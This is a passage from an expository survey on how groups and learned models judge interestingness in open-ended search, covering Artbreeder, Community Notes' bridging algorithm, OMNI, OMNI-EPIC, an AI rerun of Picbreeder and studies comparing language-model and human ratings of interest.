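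Separate lines, as on Picbreeder, avoid such conflicts but don't guarantee variety. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from Artbreeder, the successor to Ganbreeder. The site holds daily "remix parties" that begin with a single image, and users can build on any entry. As a party went on, the images became simpler and less novel, meaning more probable given the images from other parties. They also seemed to drift toward common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

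Novelty declined over time, but an image that appeared one standard deviation later was only about 0.01 standard deviations less novel. The number of parents had a larger effect, and an increase of one standard deviation reduced novelty by 0.13. Blending many pictures thus seems to work like averaging many votes. Choosing parents that differed more from one another increased novelty, but only by 0.03.

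On Artbreeder, more novel images received more likes, but users remixed them slightly less often, possibly because simple images are easier to modify. Youngblood and colleagues urge caution about this result because their model explained only 9 percent of the variation in remixes. If the result holds, a program that bred from the most liked images would produce different images from one that bred from the most remixed.

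### When people can see what is popular

Votes reveal less about people's own tastes when voters can see what others chose. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they wanted. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others, assigned at random to eight separate "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the experiment in effect repeated the same process eight times.

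To measure inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient. If mᵢ is song i's share of downloads and S is the number of songs, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S · Σₖ mₖ).

G is 0 when all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 when one song gets everything. Four songs with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give G = 0.45.

The unpredictability of a song is the average difference in its share between two worlds:

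uᵢ = Σ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| / (number of pairs of worlds),

where mᵢⱼ is song i's share in world j and the sum covers every pair of worlds j and k. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. If a song got 10 percent of downloads in four worlds and 2 percent in the other four, 16 pairs would differ by 8 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be about 4.6 points.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in the worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

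The second experiment showed listeners which songs were popular and also made those songs easier to find, so we can't tell whether the effect came from copying or exposure. In the first experiment, the songs' positions were random, so the download counts alone must have caused the effect. Breeding from the early winners could amplify such accidents, as in the example of the ten equally liked flowers.

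### Making room for unpopular work

The simplest remedy is to hide the counts and show some artifacts at random. Picbreeder's front page did this with eight pictures at a time, but in a collection of 7,500, a given picture would appear only about once every 940 page loads.

A program can use people's attention more efficiently by favoring artifacts that few people have seen. One standard rule for bandit problems gives each artifact the score

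x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the share of viewers who chose it, n is the number of times the program has shown it, and t is the total number of times the program has shown anything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 viewers chose one picture and 10 of 50 chose another. The first leads by 100 to 10 in raw votes, but the scores are 0.22 and 0.73, so the program shows the second picture next. As more people see it, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks. This corrects for unequal exposure, but it can't tell whether viewers were copying one another.

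Another remedy is to make similar artifacts compete mainly with each other. NEAT does this with fitness sharing, which divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. Suppose each of the four styles in the opening example were a species, with its average rating as its fitness. The population would settle where every style had the same fitness per picture, with the bland style at 30 percent and each favorite at about 23 percent. A popular style gets a larger share of the population but cannot take over. But the result depends on how the programmer defines similarity, because the bland style would win again if all four belonged to one species.

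### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on agreement among people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a note originally needed at least 84 percent favorable ratings. A large political camp could therefore publish notes without anyone else's support.

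In February 2022, the platform switched to a model that predicts how user u will rate note n:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5, and not helpful as 0. The term μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement, which the program works out from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their side. The program publishes a note if iₙ reaches 0.4 and the note passes further checks.

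Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the axis and 10 are at −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. If everyone in the large group and nobody in the small group finds a note helpful, its average rating is 0.9, so it passes the old test. Fitting these ratings requires 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.2 and the note fails the new test. A note that 80 percent of each group finds helpful would fail the old test but pass the new one, with iₙ = 0.5. This example leaves out that the real program also pulls its estimates toward zero when it has few ratings.

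Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Contributors became less divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Independent evaluators scored later notes higher on average than earlier ones (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that bridging improved the notes is therefore weak, and other changes on the platform may have contributed to the decline in polarization.

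The model can reward agreement only across the divisions it represents. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from the middle. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and a model with two axes also gave them low helpfulness scores. But a model with one axis cannot represent the support they received from people on one side of the second divide.

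A shortage of raters can also keep notes from appearing. The published share was 7.76 percent for notes in Greek, compared with 10.85 percent overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent.

Bridging can also be manipulated. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings in which a minority of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the simulations showed that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that, after adjusting for ideology, the model gives every rater equal weight when estimating helpfulness, including those who pay no attention to quality. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) raises the concern that the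 system pressures minority raters to follow the majority. Contributors may get negative feedback for endorsing a note that the system later classifies as unhelpful.

Agreement between opponents is useful evidence about a factual note, because it makes partisan bias a less likely reason for the approval. With pictures or music, it may only show that nobody objects. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used a model like X's alongside a simpler form of bridging called max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its support in the group that supports it least. Applied to the four styles of picture, max-min agreement chooses the bland one by 6 to 2, an even wider margin than averaging. The method is reasonable when people need a statement they can all accept, but it is a poor way to find things a few people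 might love.

### Modeling several tastes

A similar model can also treat different tastes separately. Andreou and Sirivianos note that ordinary recommender systems use the product of fᵤ and fₙ to find items that suit a particular user, whereas Community Notes sets that product aside to find notes that suit both camps. An open-ended search could use such predictions to maintain a separate line of search for each group.

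Models trained on comparisons usually give each artifact a single score, r. The predicted probability that someone prefers artifact a to artifact b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. In the opening example, for each group's favorite style, the other two groups prefer the bland style, so a single-score model trained on everyone's comparisons would rank the bland style first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on such comparisons, can favor the majority in the same way.

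A pluralistic preference model gives each group g its own scores and weights them by the group's share of the population, w_g:

P(a preferred to b) = Σ_g w_g · σ(r_g(a) − r_g(b)).

Training can estimate from people's answers which of them belong in the same group, so the groups don't need labels. The program can then breed from each group's highest-scoring artifacts.

Telling disagreement apart from uncertainty requires several judgments from the same person. If everyone makes only one comparison, a two-to-one preference for a bland style could mean that a third of people firmly disagree, or that everyone is somewhat unsure. Community Notes counts only raters who have submitted at least ten ratings. With enough data, a more detailed model can be worthwhile. In Andreou and Sirivianos's analysis, adding a second axis improved predictions of unseen ratings, while a third added little.

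### Whose taste counts

Choosing any rule for combining judgments means deciding whose taste matters. Averaging assumes that a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another. Keeping anything that someone loves favors enthusiasts, while max-min agreement lets even a tiny group block what everyone else wants.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the groups. Suppose a program averages the scores of groups rather than individuals, and its designer counts group A as three groups because its members belong to three clubs. The average for A's favorite rises to (10 + 10 + 10 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 6.8, which beats the bland style's average, although nobody's taste has changed. A model that infers groups from ratings avoids this choice, but the designer still decides how many groups or axes it may use.

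People who participate more have more influence, even before any rule for combining judgments is applied. Ratings on Community Notes have a Gini coefficient of 0.718 across raters, so a small minority cast most of them. A few enthusiasts also did much of the work on Picbreeder. A program could limit each person's weight, but it would then lose some of the judgments from the people most willing to provide them.

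The choice of rule for combining judgments matters less when people have similar tastes, as mathematicians do to some extent, or when a search can keep many artifacts instead of choosing one winner. The program can easily store a separate line of artifacts for every group, but nobody has time to look through them all, so it still needs a rule for what to show first.

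## Letting a learned model choose in people's place

When a search produces more results than people can review, researchers can train a model on the choices people have already made and let it judge the rest.

### Models of one person's taste

In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried to automate the user's choices, three years after Sims published his evolved pictures. They trained neural networks on the preferences a user had shown while breeding images, then used the networks to evolve similar images. They compared five network designs and reported both successes and shortcomings.

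Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, kept the person involved. Their program, The Approximate User, shows a grid of, for example, 15 designs, and the person picks the best ones. It records that the person prefers these to the rest, and trains three small neural networks to predict which of any two designs the person would choose. The networks then evaluate the designs in an evolutionary search, which runs for 25 generations of 75 designs before the person sees another grid. Each round of human choice therefore guides about 1,900 evaluations instead of 15.

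The program also assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, and it records that preference too. In Hornby and Bongard's example, five direct preferences among six designs yield nine comparisons to train on. This works only if the person's taste stays the same, but people breeding pictures often change their minds about what they are looking for.

The Approximate User was up to 2.7 times faster than ordinary interactive evolution and up to 15 times more reliable at getting close to the best result. But the "user" in these tests was another program, which scored drawings of four joined lines by how nearly they formed a square. Fatigue and changes in taste didn't affect its choices. The networks could evidently learn a simple, fixed preference from a few choices, which is much easier than learning a person's taste in pictures.

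*Breaking the Mould* (2020) describes an art program that trains neural networks to tell its own images from those of famous artists, then uses the networks to move its style away from its earlier work. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2013) describes a program that uses no human examples. It evolves spaceships for arcade games, trains a network on the results, and uses that network to measure novelty in the next round. The measure keeps changing as the search goes on, but it isn't based on what people like.

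### The innovation engine

By 2015, image classifiers were good enough to evaluate pictures without imitating any particular user. A classifier is a neural network that scores how likely a picture is to belong to each of a fixed set of categories. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used one to automate Picbreeder, and called the result an innovation engine.

*Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) explains how the program worked. It bred CPPNs, as Picbreeder did, and sorted the pictures they produced with MAP-Elites. Its 1,000 categories, such as banana and basketball, came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs. It rated each picture by the classifier's confidence that the picture belonged to the category.

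Suppose the collection holds one picture that the classifier scores 0.40 as a banana and another that it scores 0.10 as a lemon. The program mutates the banana, and the offspring scores 0.35 as a banana and 0.20 as a lemon. The offspring doesn't beat its parent as a banana, but it replaces the stored lemon because its lemon score is higher. A search for bananas alone would have discarded it. Because every picture competes in all 1,000 categories, one category can supply stepping stones for another.

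The classifier also removed the need for a programmer to define novelty. A program that measures novelty pixel by pixel can keep producing new kinds of static indefinitely, but this one could fill a new category only by making an image that the classifier recognized as a different kind of object. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) reports that some of the images resembled strawberries, televisions and donuts. A university art show accepted some of the work and gave it an award.

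Lehman and colleagues extended the method to the three-dimensional objects of Endless Forms. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences, so an object had to look right from every angle to score well. An object with a confidence of 0.9 from every angle scored 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, but if one confidence dropped to 0.1, the score fell to about 0.06. The researchers also let the background color evolve, since a classifier trained on photographs may recognize a fish only against blue. For very specific categories, such as dog breeds, they added broader ones like "dog" so that evolution could find a general dog shape before a particular breed.

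The main weakness of the innovation engine is that it rewards images for being recognizable, which is different from being interesting. Its classifier favors clear examples of things people have already named, so a fascinating picture of something with no name has no category to fill. Lehman and colleagues accept that the engine's measure of what is interesting is fixed. The classifier's confidence is also an imperfect sign of recognizability. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* notes that the same research team showed how easily evolved images can fool such networks.

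### How OMNI chooses what to practice

Language models made it possible to ask a model directly what is interesting. OMNI does this to choose practice tasks for an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It first identifies the tasks the agent is currently getting better at, then asks a language model which of them are interesting.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the first part from earlier work on learning progress, the recent change in how often an agent succeeds at a task. OMNI tests the agent periodically and keeps two running averages of its success rate. The fast average follows the test results, and the slow average follows the fast one. If s is the latest success rate and a is a number between 0 and 1, the updates are

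fast ← (1 − a) · fast + a · s

slow ← (1 − a) · slow + a · fast,

and learning progress is the gap |fast − slow|.

Suppose an agent has always failed at a task, then suddenly starts to succeed 40 percent of the time and stays at that level. With a = 0.5, the averages change as follows:

| Tests since the change | Fast average | Slow average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
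| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.398 | 0.392 | 0.006 |

The gap between the averages appears when the agent's ability changes and closes once it settles, whether the agent has mastered the task or got stuck. It also appears when the agent gets worse, so OMNI returns to tasks the agent is forgetting. Zhang and colleagues adjust the averages to give more weight to changes at low success rates, where learning is harder. They also correct for how often an agent acting at random would succeed.

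Learning progress doesn't distinguish new skills from trivial variations, so an agent can keep learning the variations, which is called the silverware problem. The language model is meant to make this distinction. Its prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks the agent does well and the candidate tasks to learn next, and sets the goal of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". The prompt also includes examples of how to choose, so the researchers' taste influences the choices here too.

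OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of every task the model calls boring by 0.001. Take 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with equal learning progress. Without the model, interesting tasks would get 15/105, or 14 percent, of the agent's practice. With it, they get

15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) = 15 / 15.09 ≈ 99.4 percent.

With such a strong penalty, some mistakes do much more harm than others. If the model wrongly labels one boring task interesting, the agent spends about a sixteenth of its practice on it. If the model wrongly labels one of the 15 interesting tasks boring, the agent practices that task about once in 14,000 attempts instead of once in 15. The agent would almost never practice a stepping stone that looks dull, unless the model relabeled it later as the agent's abilities grew.

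### Results in three environments

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft where an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They removed the survival parts of the game, which left 15 of its 22 tasks, and declared those 15 interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones with different numbers, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, to represent challenges far beyond its ability. An agent that practiced tasks at random would therefore spend 91 percent of its time on impossible ones.

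The second environment, BabyAI, is a grid of rooms containing balls, keys, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks are sequences of up to five instructions, such as going to one object and then picking up another. GPT-3 judged the Crafter tasks, and the newer GPT-4 judged those in BabyAI.

The third environment, AI2-THOR, is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. Here GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

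The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 percent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 percent in AI2-THOR.

| Tasks learned | Random practice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
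| AI2-THOR (no limit) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents learned even more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, though they hardly practiced them, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect five pieces. The gains in BabyAI were small in absolute terms. Average success across all tasks rose from 0.59 percent with learning progress alone to 0.75 percent with OMNI.

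These results show that avoiding near-duplicates helps an agent learn. They are weaker evidence about whether the model shares people's sense of what is interesting, because the researchers decided in advance which Crafter tasks were interesting. OMNI performed almost as well as a version with an ideal judge that the researchers had built, but recognizing that "collect seven wood" resembles "collect six wood" doesn't take much taste. Zhang and colleagues also tried boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or reworded them. OMNI again did better than learning progress alone, but the researchers had defined what was boring in these tests too.

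The AI2-THOR comparison has a different problem. The other two methods received randomly generated tasks, which could require the agent to meet up to ten conditions in sequence. One required the agent to pick up and break an egg, then put a potato in the sink and slice some bread. Most of these tasks were too hard, whereas OMNI used GPT-4 to generate tasks meant to be learnable. OMNI's advantage may therefore come more from the suitable difficulty of its tasks than from how interesting they were. A fairer test would have compared OMNI with a model that proposed equally easy tasks without being instructed to make them interesting.

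Learning progress can also miss improvement that hasn't yet led to success. Zhang and colleagues imagine a robot that handles delicate objects well but has never managed to peel an egg. Its success rate stays at zero, so its measured progress does too, although it may be close to succeeding. They suggest giving a language model the agent's full history and letting the model judge progress as well as interest.

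### Tasks written as code

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI could choose only from the tasks provided, and even in AI2-THOR it was confined to one kitchen. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models write new environments as computer programs. In principle this allows any task that a computer can simulate, but the experiments used a single physics simulator, and the main ones used a small robot that could move, turn and jump.

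OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks the robot has learned and tasks it has failed. The archive starts with three task descriptions written in ordinary language. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it. A language model uses these to propose a new task that the robot could plausibly learn. Another call to a language model turns the proposal into code that builds the scene, moves its parts and defines the reward. If the code doesn't run, the error message goes back to the model for up to five rounds of corrections.

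A language model then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. If not, the program discards it. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has mastered. A success detector then checks whether the robot completed the task. If the robot fails, a language model can revise the task, for example by making it easier, before the program files it as a failure.

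In one run of OMNI-EPIC, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system generated a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't involve pushing. The robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected only one task. Most of the selection for interest must have happened earlier, when the language model chose which tasks to propose.

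A language model also writes the code for the success detector. Faldor and colleagues tried using models that take images of the robot as input instead, but found them too inaccurate at the time. They keep the detector separate from the reward because a useful reward often needs to be more complicated. To teach a robot to run forward, for instance, the reward might favor speed and regular leg movements, while the detector only checks how far the robot got.

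OMNI-EPIC tested its success detector by asking fifty participants whether the robot had completed its tasks. Their answers matched the detector's 72.7 percent of the time. They did not judge whether the tasks were interesting, which is a harder question. The detector's mistakes can affect the archive used to generate later tasks.

Faldor and colleagues tested the value of judging interest by removing the interestingness check and every request for interesting tasks from the prompts. The archive became less diverse. This is useful evidence because they measured diversity by how widely the tasks spread across a map of their meanings, without asking a model what was interesting. However, they ran each version only three times. With no real difference, all three runs of the full system would still beat all three runs of the reduced version by chance one time in twenty.

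They also counted the tasks that were suitably difficult, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system did better on this measure, and the count was still rising when the runs ended. But the measure clearly favors the full system, because both use a language model to judge what is interesting.

### A language model plays Picbreeder

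The 2026 rerun of Picbreeder by Earle and colleagues shows more clearly what happens when a model replaces people, because the model's choices can be compared with the archive of human choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, made all the choices. In each session, it looked at 100 pictures from the shared archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents from 15 candidates at a time for 20 generations before publishing a picture with a title. Separate copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers fixed the session length because the model published quickly and quit when it was free to stop.

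Each run had 2,000 sessions, or about 40,000 rounds of choice, and the team ran each setup six times. They measured how closely the archive came to depicting 1,824 everyday things, and how widely its pictures spread out in appearance and in meaning. Higher scores are better:

| Who or what chose | Everyday things depicted | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
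| Model, standard setup | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model was much better than chance at producing recognizable pictures, but in the standard setup it produced hardly more variety. It kept branching from the same pictures, so the archive filled with dozens of minor variations on foxes and fishbones. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random ones increased variety without reducing recognizability, though the pictures looked less refined. The model's lineages moved in smaller steps than the human lineage that led from a face to a car. According to *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the project's website, the model reached a car through pictures it titled "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard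 View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament".

With no memory of its session, the model often published duplicates, and letting it remember one previous round helped. But when it could remember ten rounds, it kept returning to the tops of soda cans. In one such run, every picture on the top-rated list was a soda-can lid with a perfect score of 5. The ratings did not correct this repetition because the same model bred the pictures and rated them.

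Earle and colleagues also tried to imitate the variety of human tastes by giving the model different personalities written by another language model. With ten personalities, each kept building on its own pictures. One, whose instructions mentioned the color of terracotta clay, published a large set of nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, the 100 pictures on display were less likely to include any made under the same personality, so the model had to build on something unfamiliar. Variety of meaning then slightly exceeded the human score. However, 10 to 20 percent of these archives consisted of noisy patterns that people can't interpret, which may have inflated the score because it depended on a model's captions.

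Gemini 3 Pro is more advanced than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did worse, with an even stronger tendency to keep perfecting particular forms. Smaller models drifted toward noise. Google has since released stronger models, which may behave differently, but skill at other tasks is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will explore.

### What remains of the human role

Nobody chose pictures during these runs or picked tasks for OMNI's agents as they trained. People contributed earlier, by writing the text and labeling the images that the models learned from. They weren't judging robot tasks or evolved pictures, and most had no idea that anyone would use their words this way. They also can't change their minds when a search produces something they never imagined, as a Picbreeder user could when an alien's eyes began to look like wheels.

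The researchers running these systems still make a few decisions that shape the whole search. They write the prompts and the first tasks, set the penalty for boredom, and decide how long a session lasts. They make these decisions before seeing what the search will find.

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) doubt that human interest is the right thing to imitate. A person and an AI system know different things and learn in different ways, so what teaches one may not teach the other. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn next. In fields that people haven't explored, it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

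Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose to measure interest by how much more a system can expect to compress what it knows. Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that can reproduce some data x within r steps of computation. As r grows, Kʳ(x) can only stay the same or fall. Each fall means that the system has found a shorter description, perhaps by finding a pattern. Data are interesting if more falls are likely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of another fall shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and their experiments with three simple kinds of computer program are consistent with this. This lends some support to OMNI's practice of leaving tasks where progress has stalled. But a system that followed this measure alone would not necessarily discover things that people value.

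Zhang and colleagues propose correcting a model of interestingness with new human judgments as often as necessary, because they expect any such model to develop faults once a search optimizes against it. This need not take many judgments. In a run like Earle's, people checking one choice in every hundred would look at about 400 grids of pictures, as many as in 20 average Picbreeder sessions.

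## How closely models match what people find interesting

OMNI uses a language model to pick an agent's practice tasks, which makes sense only if the model's choices resemble the ones people would make. Researchers have tested this by having models and people judge the same things. Interpreting the results requires knowing how well random guessing would do and how often people agree with one another. For example, a model that matches people's judgments 70 percent of the time does poorly if people agree with each other 95 percent of the time, but very well if they agree only 72 percent of the time.

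### Agreement on average

High agreement between a model and people can mean very little if both give almost every item the same answer. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) asked online workers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each of 1,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr was interesting. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers on 92.9 percent of the photographs, but only because both nearly always answered yes. Another model, Llama 3.2, answered yes even more often and agreed with the majority on 97.1 percent.

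The researchers then asked which of two photographs was more interesting. Five people judged each of 2,500 pairs, and GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. In 36 percent of pairs, it chose whichever photograph came second, so the researchers dropped those pairs. On the rest, it sided with the majority 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement was 73.8 percent where at least four of the five people agreed, and 56.5 percent where they were more divided. A search that had to use every pair would do worse. If position settled the dropped pairs, overall agreement would be about

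0.64 × 66.2 + 0.36 × 50 ≈ 60 percent.

GPT-4o predicted people's choices slightly better than earlier methods did. One earlier method, picking the photograph with more comments on Flickr, matched people's choices 68.0 percent of the time when they largely agreed. GPT-4o also did not represent different audiences. When Abdullahu and Grabner told it to answer as a man or woman of a certain age from North America or Africa, its choice never changed in the 116 pairs where the order of the photographs made no difference.

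Models matched people more closely on mathematics problems. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people with college mathematics experience each rate ten problems from 0 to 100. The problems came from a set of 18, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Twelve models rated the same problems. The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. Comparing one half of the people with the other gave 0.72, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. However, 18 problems is a small test, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", is obviously dull.

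The models' ratings of how interesting a problem was also tended to track their ratings of its difficulty very closely. The R² between the two ratings was 0.47 for a typical person and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A search meant to make problems more interesting could instead make them harder if it relied on one of these models.

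A model can also match people's average rating but miss the range of their tastes. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far ratings must move, on average, to turn one set into the other. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model always gives it 50. The averages are identical, but the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20 points. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the people. The closest model was Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, at 12.4 points.

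Pooling the ratings of several models brought them closer to people's ratings. The best pool combined three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3, and its ratings were 9.1 points from people's. The researchers tried every possible combination, so some pool was bound to match well by luck, but pools chosen using some of the problems did just as well on the others.

The models were worse at capturing people's reasons. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 participants rated how important qualities such as a simple and elegant statement are in making a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers for each quality.

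### Judging what machines make

An open-ended search mostly evaluates what it generates itself, so agreement with people on human-written problems matters only if it extends to machine-written ones. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants who didn't know where the problems came from. The participants found many of the problems interesting, and average ratings for the three models ranged from about 59 to 63.

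The models that had best matched people on human-written problems were no better than the others at judging machine-written ones. Across models, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was −0.45, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Even the best judge of the machine-written problems had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings (R² of about 0.11). Agreement may have dropped partly because the new set contained no trivial sums, which are easy to tell apart from interesting problems. The machine-written problems also differed systematically from human ones in content, so the models may have been judging unfamiliar material.

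Model judges and experts also disagree about research questions. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), model judges rated machine-written questions as highly novel and heavily favored them over questions drawn from real papers. Experts in the field preferred the human questions, which they found broader and less obvious. If a search used these judges, their ratings would give little indication that its output had become predictable.

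### Research ideas

The largest early study was Gu and Krenn's *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024). They had GPT-4 propose personalized collaborations to 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organization. The leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 to 5. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

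Gu and Krenn then tested whether models could pick out that quarter. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen interesting idea above a randomly chosen uninteresting one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a judge gives two interesting ideas scores of 9 and 5, and three uninteresting ones 7, 4 and 2. The interesting idea scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

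GPT-4o reached 0.67 by comparing ideas two at a time, and the older GPT-3.5 reached 0.60. A small neural network trained on the leaders' ratings reached 0.63 without using the text of the ideas. It used only data on the scientific concepts involved, such as how often papers mentioned them together. About half of the five ideas it ranked highest had earned a 4 or 5, twice the rate for ideas chosen at random. Each idea was rated only by the scientist it was written for, so the study can't show whether a colleague would have predicted the ratings any better.

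Some researchers avoid the cost of expert ratings by using citations as a record of the community's taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on citations and found that it generalized to later years and unfamiliar fields. But citations may not reflect interest. In Gu and Krenn's study, ideas built on concepts with high predicted citations scored slightly lower for interest than ideas built on random concepts (2.35 versus 2.45), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

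Newer models still have trouble with expert judgments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about. An experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark on an estimated 77 percent of the resulting 92 pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60 percent. With so few pairs, chance alone could easily move the model's figure by 5 points, so the model was probably better than guessing but clearly worse than the researchers. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model did little reasoning, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

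Many models also avoid extreme ratings. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4, rate the novelty of research ideas from a set of 1,381 written by experts and scored by people. The models' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale. This makes them less useful in a search, where the judge's main task is to find the few exceptional candidates.

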